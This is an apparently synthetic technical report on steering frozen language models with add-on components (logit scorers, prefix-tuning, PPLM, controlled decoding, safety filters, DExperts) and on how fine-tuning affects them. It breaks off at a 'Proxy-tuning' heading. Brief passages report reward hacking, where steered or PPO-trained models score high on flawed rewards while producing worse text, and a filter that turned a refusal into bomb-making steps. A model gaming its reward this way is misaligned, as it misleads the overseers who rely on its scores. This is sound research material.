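# Add-on components that steer a frozen language model, and what later fine-tuning does to them

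## What an add-on is and where it attaches

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. How it writes depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Developers who want different behaviour usually train the model further, which changes its weights. They can also freeze the model, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and attach an add-on. An add-on is a small, separately stored component, trained or fitted to data, that changes the frozen model's output as it writes. The model it attaches to is called the base model.

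Add-ons are attractive mostly for practical reasons. One copy of a large model can serve many purposes, each with its own small file, and removing the file restores the original model. But Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that providers and users often train language models further for particular tasks. An add-on built for one model may then be attached to a rather different one.

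### One step of generation

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A transformer, the standard design for large language models, passes each vector through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds the update to it.

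Attention heads produce part of what a layer adds to the hidden state. An attention head compares the current token with the ones before it, gives each a weight, and sums information from them in proportion to those weights. The hidden state for "it" can therefore contain information about a chicken mentioned several words earlier.

After the last layer, the hidden state of the latest token meets the unembedding matrix, which converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. In the small model that Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* takes apart, the matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it alone holds about 38.6 million weights. The softmax function then makes probabilities of the logits. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

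p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u.

In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole step. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 before the softmax makes the draw more predictable. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59.

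The unembedding matrix and softmax together are often called the "language modeling head". This is an output head, a part that maps hidden states to scores. Many add-ons are also output heads of some kind. An attention head is a different component, which moves information between tokens inside a layer.

### A two-token example

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. When there are just two candidate tokens, one desired and one undesired, the desired token's logit minus the other's is called the log-odds. If the log-odds is x, the desired token has probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

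If the base model gives the desired token a probability of 0.50, the token's log-odds are 0. An add-on that contributes +2 raises the log-odds to 2, so the odds go from even to about 7.4 to 1 and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

The same +2 raises the desired token's probability much less when the base model strongly favors other tokens. At log-odds of −4, the probability starts at 0.02 and the add-on lifts it only to 0.12. The add-on shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but a reader who looked only at the resulting text would call one a success and the other a failure.

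*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this operation. Its method, SWAI, starts with texts labelled for a style such as politeness and counts tokens to score how strongly each one is associated with that style. At each step, it looks at the tokens the model already ranks highest and adds a constant to the logits of those with the best style scores. The scores come from counts rather than a trained network, which is why the definition of an add-on has to say "trained or fitted". On a reading-level task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy peaked at a constant of 1.5, so +2 is a plausible size.

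The drawback of a stronger push is that it moves the model further from what it would otherwise write. The standard measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution p and an original q, it is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 produces a KL divergence of 0.33 (in natural logarithms). Doubling the push to +4 raises the probability to 0.98 and the divergence to 0.60, so the last ten percentage points add almost as much divergence as the first 38. Many steering methods penalize KL divergence to limit this drift.

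### Fine-tuning and activation steering

Fine-tuning is further training of the model's own weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained to predict the next token on example requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) summarises DPO as recasting the preference objective, with its KL penalty, as a classification loss. Jurafsky and Martin reserve the term "base model" for a model that has not yet been fine-tuned in any of these ways. In this report, the term means whatever model an add-on attaches to, even a chat model that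 has already been fine-tuned.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an efficient form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The developer can keep the change in a separate file or merge it into the weights permanently. An unmerged LoRA still belongs with fine-tuning, despite its close resemblance to an add-on, because the file contains a change to the weights.

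Activation steering changes the hidden states during generation. Glass and colleagues describe running the model on prompts that bring out some behaviour and on prompts that do not, averaging the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer, and subtracting the second average from the first to get a steering vector d. Adding d to the hidden state h during generation, h′ = h + d, encourages the behaviour. Removing the part of h that lies along d suppresses it. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reviews the finding that a single such direction controls whether a model refuses requests. Developers can also write some of these edits permanently into the weights, which is called embedded steering.

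A steering vector stored in its own file and applied at run time fully meets the definition of an add-on. But researchers treat activation steering as a separate family with its own methods and failures, and it is more useful here as a comparison than as another entry in the list.

### Four places to attach a part

An add-on can change the logits from outside the base model. The base model computes its logits as usual, and the program adds a second set of scores to them before the softmax. These scores may come from a table like SWAI's, another language model, or a learned scorer that rates unfinished text. This kind of add-on doesn't need access to the base model's hidden states, but it must share the base model's vocabulary or translate between vocabularies.

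One step further in, an add-on can attach at the output layer, where it reads the final hidden state before the model applies the unembedding matrix. It then either corrects that vector or adjusts the logits directly. The hidden state is a much richer input than the text alone, but using it makes the add-on depend on how the particular model encodes information.

A side network is a small network that runs beside the base model. It reads hidden states from several layers without altering them and contributes its result at or near the end of the base model.

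The remaining option is to give the model extra vectors to attend to. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) is an early example. An ordinary prompt steers a model because later tokens attend to it, but the prompt has to consist of real words. *Prefix-Tuning* removes that requirement by placing a few invented positions before the input, ten by default, and setting their hidden states at every layer from a trainable matrix. The frozen model then processes the input normally, and its attention heads attend to the invented positions as if they were tokens. Training maximises the probability of the correct output, as in fine-tuning, but changes only the matrix. Optimising the matrix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

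On three datasets where GPT-2 had to describe a table in words, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model performed about as well as full fine-tuning. It also beat adapters (small trained layers inserted into the model) of the same size by an average of 4.1 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. Prefixes did worse than fine-tuning when a different model, BART, summarised news articles. Fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, while a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05 and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang also stressed that prefixes are modular, so each user could have a private one and a single shared model could process different users' requests in the same batch.

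Others classify these methods differently. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, divides inference-time methods into prompting, manipulation of hidden states and decoding algorithms. An and colleagues group prefix-tuning with methods that change the weights, calling it training-based steering because its control signal is learned and tied to one model. They have a point about the tie, since a prefix consists of hidden states in the internal coordinates of the model it was trained with, and the same numbers may not have the same effect in a changed model. Later fine-tuning is therefore probably less likely to disrupt add-ons that handle only text than add-ons that read or supply hidden states. This is a guess based on how they attach to the model, and experiments on durability have to test it.

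### The first plug-and-play models

The idea of steering a frozen language model with a tiny attachment took hold in 2019 with PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues proposed in *Plug and Play Language Models*. They steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, using either a list of topic words, which needed no training, or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text x given an attribute a is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x). The language model supplies p(x), so the attachment only needs to estimate p(a|x), which even a crude classifier can do.

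The classifier scores text but does not generate it, so PPLM uses gradients to steer the language model. At every step, the model runs forward and the classifier scores how well the passage fits the attribute. A backward pass then computes how to change the model's stored attention keys and values for the preceding text to raise that score. PPLM shifts them slightly and repeats the update, 3 to 10 times in practice, then runs the model forward with the altered keys and values and samples one token. Without further constraints, this procedure soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM adds a KL penalty and mixes the steered probabilities with the original ones. Setting the steering strength to zero recovers plain GPT-2.

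Human raters judged 11.1% of plain GPT-2's passages to be on the requested topic. The gradient updates raised that share to 46.9%, and also generating several passages and keeping the best raised it to 51.7%. For sentiment, the updates alone raised the share of passages with the right tone from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Choosing the best of several unsteered samples reached a similar 41.5% without reducing fluency. The updates improved on this only when combined with such selection, which brought the share to 73.7%.

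PPLM's main drawback was that it was slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, timed it on the larger GPT2-XL, with ten updates per step. The model took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 3.116 with PPLM, or about 15 seconds against more than 13 minutes for a 256-token passage. Their own method, GeDi, took 0.095 seconds per token. It runs a smaller language model twice, once with a label for the wanted attribute and once with a label for its opposite, and compares the two runs to get a class probability for every possible next token at once, without a backward pass.

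Dathathri and colleagues had argued that shifting hidden representations, as PPLM does, works better than reweighting the output. In their tests, it kept 47.8% of outputs on topic, against 35.7% for a simple reweighting baseline. But GeDi also reweights the output, and it slightly outdid PPLM on sentiment, so the baseline probably did worse because of the scores it used, not because it acted on the output. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) cites PPLM, GeDi and two other methods of the period, DExperts and FUDGE, as evidence that mechanisms operating only during generation can materially change a frozen model's behaviour. Topic and sentiment scores do not measure detailed control of content, which is needed to describe a table correctly. Li and Liang noted that neither PPLM nor GeDi offers a straightforward way to achieve it.

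### What "robust to fine-tuning" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different experiments, and a good result in one of them need not carry over to the others.

Suppose a developer ships an add-on and a customer then fine-tunes the base model beneath it. The add-on's file is unchanged. In the two-token example, it may still contribute +2, but if the customer's training has moved the base from 0 to −2, the sum is 0 and the desired token's probability is back at 0.50. If the add-on reads hidden states, its inputs have changed too, so its contribution may have changed from +2 to, for example, +1 or −1. Both failures can lower the desired token's probability, so the model's behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

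Embedded steering makes the +2 part of the base model's own log-odds, so there is no separate file to protect. Later training directly updates the weights that produce the +2. Glass and colleagues tested this case and found that the old behaviour can return even when the edit to the weights stays almost intact.

A customer can also fine-tune the bare model, find that it has lost some behaviour, and attach a module afterwards to restore it. The module is absent during training, so it only has to work on a model other than the one it was made for. A module that does this reliably could still fail if the customer trained with it switched on, because training would then adjust the base model to whatever the module adds. It could lower the base model's log-odds until their sum with the module's contribution fitted the new data.

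## Scorers that reweight the next token

The two-token example took the add-on's contribution of +2 as given. In practice, a prefix scorer determines which tokens' logits to adjust and by how much. It reads the unfinished text and estimates how good the finished text will be, and the program adds a scaled version of that estimate to the base model's logits. Reinforcement learning researchers call such an estimate a value function.

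The estimate is of a reward r, a numerical rating of a finished response. The reward may come from a model trained on human preferences, a safety classifier, or something as simple as the response's length.

### From a reward to a token rule

The usual objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where the constant β sets how large the penalty for drift is.

Consider a single step. Let p(z) be the base model's probability for the next token z, V(z) the value of the text with z added, and q the new distribution. The objective for this step is

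J(q) = Σ q(z) V(z) − β Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)).

Now define a candidate answer, q\*(z) = p(z) exp(V(z)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(z) exp(V(z)/β) over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q\* into the objective and collecting terms gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the unique best choice. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove this result for their token-level objective, writing λ for 1/β. The rule adds V(z)/β to each token's logit, so a smaller β means stronger steering.

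Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the rule multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing the products by their sum, 2.15, gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected value rises from 0.50 to 1.06, and subtracting the divergence of 0.30 leaves a net of about 0.77. Always choosing the third token would raise the value to 2, but the divergence would be 2.30 and the net −0.30, which is worse than not steering. Halving β to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

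### Two meanings of "value"

The derivation works for any V. Most methods define V(z) as the expected reward when the base model writes the text after z. This is easy to estimate, but it isn't quite the value needed to produce the best whole response.

RLHF applies the same objective to whole responses instead of single tokens. The same algebra then gives an optimum in which each response y has probability proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β). To sample from that distribution one token at a time, a program needs the total weight of all the responses that begin with a given token. That weight is p(z) times the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions after z. The exact value is therefore

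V\*(z) = β log E[exp(r/β)],

the log of a mean of exponentials, or log-mean-exp. It is never lower than the expected reward.

Expected reward and the log-mean-exp value can favour different tokens. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 1, while token B leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 1, so a scorer built on expected reward leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. At β = 1, the log-mean-exp value of B is 1.43, and if the base model was evenly split, B's probability rises to 0.61. The whole-response optimum favours B because it also steers the later tokens towards the ending worth 2, whereas expected reward is calculated as if the unsteered base model wrote the rest of the response. When steering is gentle (large β), the gap between the two values shrinks to roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

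Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, present the expected-reward rule as the solution to the whole-response problem, but it solves only the one-token problem. Mudgal and colleagues more carefully note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO. With expected reward, unlike with log-mean-exp, a developer can train a separate scorer for each reward and add their outputs with any weights, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations.

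A method can also aim at the whole-response optimum without scoring unfinished text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, sample four complete responses and start from the best. Their program then repeatedly cuts the response at a random point, lets the base model rewrite everything after the cut, and compares the rewards of the old and new versions. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse version, with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss of reward. Because the base model wrote the new version, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, this raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 8.8 to 44.5, though the base model had no instruction tuning and so had a lot of room to improve. Every answer requires several partial or complete rewrites, and the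 user can't see the first word until the last rewrite is done.

### Learning to score unfinished text

The oldest of the scorers considered here comes from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. FUDGE applies Bayes' rule, as PPLM did, but directly to the next token and without gradients:

P(z | text so far, a) ∝ P(z | text so far) · P(a | text so far, z).

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have attribute a. FUDGE adds the logarithm of this probability to the base model's logits. With β = 1, this logarithm is the exact log-mean-exp value for a reward that is 0 if the finished text has the attribute and minus infinity if it doesn't.

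Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of a set of labeled texts. Each prefix carries the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns to predict the label of the finished text, not just to judge the words so far. In one example, the system had to end a ten-syllable line with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

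That example comes from a test in which GPT-2 had to complete rhyming couplets from the first lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets. A correct second line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement on 10 million samples from GPT-2 and added the three log-probabilities. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the 154 lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM or the unsteered model. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, which suggests that the automatic checker rejects many valid lines. Text quality fell, with mean perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rising from 44.3 to 70.9. Because the classifier only approximates the true probability, FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute.

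Mudgal and colleagues extend this idea from yes-or-no attributes to numerical rewards. They train their prefix scorer in either of two ways.

CD-FUDGE, the simpler method, trains the scorer by regression on finished samples. The base model generates a response, the reward function rates it, and the scorer learns to predict that rating from every prefix of the response by minimising squared error. A single rating is a noisy target because the same prefix can lead to many different endings. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating, which is the expected reward V when the samples come from the base model. The noise is worst for early prefixes, where most of the text is still undecided and a wrong choice can affect the most text.

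The other method, CD-Q, uses a bootstrapped loss, in which the scorer's own predictions supply most of its training targets. To compute the target for an unfinished prefix, the program scores the text with each possible next token added, then averages those scores, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. In the three-token example, the target for the text before the choice is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, whichever token comes next in the training text. Only a finished response gets the actual reward as its target. Each update changes the prediction while holding the target fixed, and information about the reward gradually passes from predictions for later prefixes to those for earlier ones.

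Bootstrapping keeps the training targets from depending on a single sampled ending, but the targets are wrong for as long as the scorer is. Bootstrapping can use text from any source, though it needs the base model's probabilities during training, whereas regression needs text sampled from the base model. Both scorers learn how one particular base model tends to finish its text, so fine-tuning that model later can make them out of date.

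The scorers predicted human preference fairly poorly. On 1,500 test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model identified the preferred response 70.9% of the time. The scorers, trained on that model's ratings, did so 62.9% of the time with regression and 63.1% with bootstrapping, where guessing gives 50%. The responses were complete, which should be the easiest case for a prefix scorer. Mudgal and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check that a usable scorer must pass, and attribute the gap to noisy training data.

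### One token or a block of tokens

A prefix scorer can also choose among longer pieces of text. In blockwise decoding, the base model samples K continuations of M tokens each, the scorer rates them, and the program keeps the highest-rated one and repeats. This method is between token-by-token steering and best-of-K, which samples K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Mudgal and colleagues compared these methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was length, steering token by token gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the fine-tuning methods DPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-Q did better still. With six samples per block, it matched best-of-K with 50 complete samples in both length and divergence. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, probably because its length predictions were noisier.

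Length is an unusually clean reward. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering improved little on the fine-tuned baselines. Choosing among blocks of tokens helped substantially with both kinds of scorer, but neither scorer matched best-of-K. Results generally improved with block size, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

Blocks probably help because the scorer can compare them more easily than single tokens. Two candidate tokens often differ very little in expected reward, so a scorer that is right 63% of the time on whole responses will struggle to rank them. Candidates that are 32 tokens long have more room to differ. The program generates K blocks for each one it keeps, so for the same K it does about as much work as best-of-K. But it needs a smaller K, and it can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen.

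### Looking past the average

A scorer that rates an opening by its average continuation can give a low score to an opening that leads to the best results. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with film reviews. In its example, the goal is positive sentiment, and reviews that begin "The movie was" are mostly positive, while those that begin "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative. If the most positive reviews also begin with "The movie wasn't", the scorer will still steer the model away from them.

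Their method, ILQL, instead estimates what a good continuation could achieve. It learns from a fixed collection of texts with rewards, without sampling new text during training. It jointly trains Q(h, a), the value of adding token a to the text h, and V(h), the value of h before a token is chosen. Q is trained toward any immediate reward plus the V of the text that follows. V is trained toward Q with a lopsided loss called expectile regression. If τ is 0.9, errors where Q exceeds V count nine times as much as errors in the other direction. V then settles near the value of the better options in the data, and closer to the best as τ approaches 1. At τ = 0.5 it would be the ordinary average. Log-mean-exp also lies between the average and the maximum, so both approaches include in a prefix's value some of what later steering could add.

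ILQL generates text by adding a multiple of Q − V to the logits of a model that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data and then froze. Subtracting V expresses each token's value as an advantage over the current position, but it doesn't change the probabilities because V is the same for every candidate token. Q's output head scores every token in the vocabulary, so one pass through the value network covers all the candidates.

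Q scores every token, including those that hardly ever occur in the training data, and it can be badly wrong about them. The base model still gives these tokens a little probability, so if Q is too high for them, steering will promote them. Snell and colleagues therefore add a small term to the loss that lowers Q for tokens absent from the data. In a test on online comments, ILQL trained on both toxic and non-toxic comments produced fewer toxic ones than a model fine-tuned only on the non-toxic ones. The experiments all used GPT-2 small, so they are better evidence for the idea than for how well it would work on a modern model.

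### Paying for every candidate

Value-augmented sampling (VAS), from Han and colleagues, goes back to expected reward under the base model but makes different choices about training and cost. The scorer is a separate network that reads text. Its training method, TD(λ), blends the final reward with the scorer's own estimates at later positions, so it lies between the two methods of Mudgal and colleagues. (This λ controls the blend and has nothing to do with steering strength.)

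Han and colleagues also tried to learn a head that scores the whole vocabulary at once, as ILQL does, but had difficulty with so many possible tokens. VAS therefore appends each candidate token to the text and scores each result separately. Doing this for tens of thousands of tokens would be impractical, so it scores only the k most likely ones and gives the rest the average of those k scores. FUDGE similarly scores only the top 200 tokens, but it ignores the rest.

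If processing one token takes m units of compute in the base model and n in the scorer, VAS takes about m + kn per token. Best-of-N takes N(m + n), where n is the compute for the reward model. With k = 20 and a scorer as large as the base model, VAS takes about 21 times as much compute as the base model or a fine-tuned version of it, while best-of-128 takes at least 128 times as much. This agrees with the claim of Han and colleagues that best-of-128 takes at least six times as much compute as VAS. A smaller scorer reduces both the compute and the benefit. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 steered by a 1-billion-parameter scorer still won 68% of comparisons with the unsteered model.

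VAS roughly equalled best-of-128. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred VAS's summaries in 49.1% of comparisons with best-of-128, and in 60.1% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned by PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In dialogue, VAS won 55% of comparisons with DPO.

VAS needs only the most likely tokens and their scores, so it also worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights are private but whose interface returned the top five. A scorer trained on 8,000 queries with GPT-3.5's responses raised the model's success rate at using a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt contained an example. Without an example, the rate rose only from 17.4% to 27.9%. The scorer can reweight only the five tokens it receives, so it can do little if none of them is right.

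How well steering works depends heavily on the accuracy of the scores. To measure this accuracy, Han and colleagues took partial answers, had the base model finish each one ten times, and used the average reward as the true value. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples cut the scorer's squared error from 0.852 to 0.676, and the steered model's reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

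A response with a higher reward is not always better, because any method that favours high scores also favours text that the reward function overrates. This is known as reward hacking. When Han and colleagues rewarded concise summaries, PPO reached a higher reward than VAS, but GPT-4 judged PPO's summaries to be worse. That makes VAS look safer, though only on one of three summary qualities. Scorers are still prone to reward hacking, because they inherit the reward function's faults and add errors of their own. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. Adding a penalty from their length scorer removed the extra length, but also some of the improvement. They limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10, and saw significant signs of overfitting to the reward above that.

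### Filtering instead of reweighting

All the token rules so far change the probabilities at nearly every step, even when the base model would have written something acceptable. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening only when a token looks dangerous. Here V is the probability that the base model's finished response will be safe. The filter removes every token whose V is below a threshold c and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Among all distributions that exclude the removed tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base.

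With the same base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and safety values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, a filter with c = 0.5 changes nothing. The exponential rule with 1/β = 2 shifts the probabilities to 0.63, 0.29 and 0.08, although all three tokens are probably fine. If the third token's value is only 0.20, the filter removes it and raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33, while the exponential rule still gives it a probability of 0.02.

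The filter also takes little compute. The program samples one token from the base model and scores it. If the token passes, the program keeps it and moves on. If it fails, the program draws 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. The scorer is a three-layer network that reads the base model's hidden state, so it adds little work but needs access to the model's internals.

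Einbinder and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. If p is the chance of a safe response to a given prompt, the share of safe responses in which V ever drops below c is at most

c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p],

where the average is over prompts that received a safe response. The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, divided by their value at the start. Over responses that do end safely, this ratio behaves like a fair game: it starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. By a result called Ville's inequality, such a process has at most a 1 in L chance of ever reaching L. For V to fall below c, the ratio has to climb past a known level, and this gives the bound. If p were 0.86 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.3 would disturb at most 7% of safe responses.

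The bound requires the true V, which is unknown. For a learned scorer, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold c by calibration. They record the lowest score along each of a set of held-out safe responses, then set c so that at most a chosen share α of those responses would trigger the filter. This limit holds on average even for a bad scorer, provided that the calibration responses resemble those in use. But it limits only unnecessary interventions, and a bad scorer requires a lower threshold, which lets more unsafe text through.

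They tested the method on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using prompts from three safety datasets. Its responses stayed closer to the base model's than those of three competing methods that used the same scorer, and it had the best trade-off between safety and similarity to the base model. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable or better on two datasets, but no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF. The results on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, show how much the outcome depends on α.

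| Limit on unnecessary interventions (α) | Responses left unchanged | Judged harmless | Judged helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

The unsteered model was harmless 84% of the time. At α = 0.05, the filter leaves most responses unchanged but brings no measurable gain in safety. The mechanism can fairly be called "selective", but it has to change more than half of all responses to raise harmlessness to 93.5%. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because each helpfulness figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The judge also counts compliance with a harmful request as helpful, so a safety filter should cause some of the fall.

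Einbinder and colleagues argue that filtering should also tolerate scorer errors better than exponential reweighting, since an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. They added random noise to the scores and compared the filter with controlled decoding, their name for the exponential rule. The filter had the higher rate of harmless responses in 14 of 15 comparisons, but much of that lead existed before they added noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the rates without noise were 93.5% for the filter and 79.5% for the exponential rule. With noise as large as the normal variation in the scores, they were 85.0% and 82.5%. The exponential rule was also set so weakly that the score could change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, which limited the effect of noise. The experiment shows that the filter remains useful with a noisy scorer, but it is weaker evidence that filtering is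 inherently more robust.

Early prefixes were less of a problem here than the theory might suggest. On HH-RLHF, the scorer's average rating separated safe from unsafe responses almost as well over the first quarter of a response as over the last, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.952 and 0.962 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). On BeaverTails, the remaining dataset, it caught 53% of unsafe responses from the first quarter and 71% from the second. Good early scores may partly reflect the prompt, since a request for help with a crime signals risk before the model has written anything. The filter also acts on single-token scores, which are less steady than an average over a quarter of the response.

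The filter sometimes made a safe response unsafe. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history, while the filtered version began to describe how to put one together. A perfect scorer would guarantee that filtering never lowers the expected safety of a response, but a learned scorer does not. The safety figures also depend on a single judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which both labelled the scorer's training data and rated the results. If the scorer learned the judge's mistakes, the ratings would count them as correct. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of the judge's safety labels by hand and agreed with 91.4% of them.

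## Small language models whose logits are added

Prefix scorers need training data that connect unfinished text to a reward. A small language model can supply token scores without a separate reward, because it already scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, and fine-tuning it on non-toxic text, for example, shifts those scores. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) added the difference between two small models' scores to the logits of a frozen base model.

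### Why the difference

Let z be the base model's logits, z⁺ those of a small "expert" trained on the desired kind of text, and z⁻ those of a small "anti-expert". The steered logits are

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where α sets the strength. Equivalently, the program multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales. In DExperts the anti-expert is a model trained on undesirable text. Later work mostly uses the expert's untuned twin, meaning the same small model before fine-tuning, so the difference contains only what fine-tuning changed.

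Suppose a developer has trained a small model to be polite and wants a large one to answer politely too. The question is what the capital of Australia is, and the answer so far reads "The capital is". Three tokens are in the running, with these invented logits:

| Token | Large base | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Difference | Steered (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
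| Sydney | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| obviously | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The large model starts with probabilities of 0.47 for "Canberra", 0.06 for "Sydney" and 0.47 for the rude option, "obviously". Steering changes these to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so "obviously" becomes less likely while "Canberra" stays 7.4 times as likely as "Sydney". The small model wrongly prefers "Sydney" both before and after its politeness training, so subtracting the untuned model's logits from the tuned model's cancels the mistake. Adding the tuned model's logits alone would give 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, which makes the wrong answer "Sydney" more likely and leaves "obviously" as likely as "Canberra".

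### DExperts

Liu and colleagues first tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They trained the expert on 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. DExperts with α = 2 cut this to 12.8%, and GeDi cut it to 21.7%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with DExperts and to 60.0 with GeDi.

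Human raters saw a smaller effect. Comparing single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Much of the difference between the human and classifier results probably comes from how toxicity was measured, since the classifier's figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway.

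The non-toxic expert, used without the base model, still gave a toxic continuation for 46% of prompts. The positive-sentiment expert, trained on about 5,000 positive film reviews, tended to turn every text towards films when used alone. On neutral prompts it produced 79.8% positive text at a perplexity of 64.3, compared with 94.5% at 45.8 for DExperts. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, it produced more positive text than DExperts, 43.8% against 36.4%. These comparisons replace the base model with the expert, so they don't directly test adding the expert's logits to the base model's with nothing subtracted.

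The ratio of the two small models' probabilities can be very large even for a token to which both assign almost no probability. DExperts therefore discards the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the difference, so the small models can only reorder tokens that are already plausible under the base model. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, whose interface returned only the top 100 log-probabilities. It reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation there from 51.5% to 11.1%.

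### Proxy-tuning

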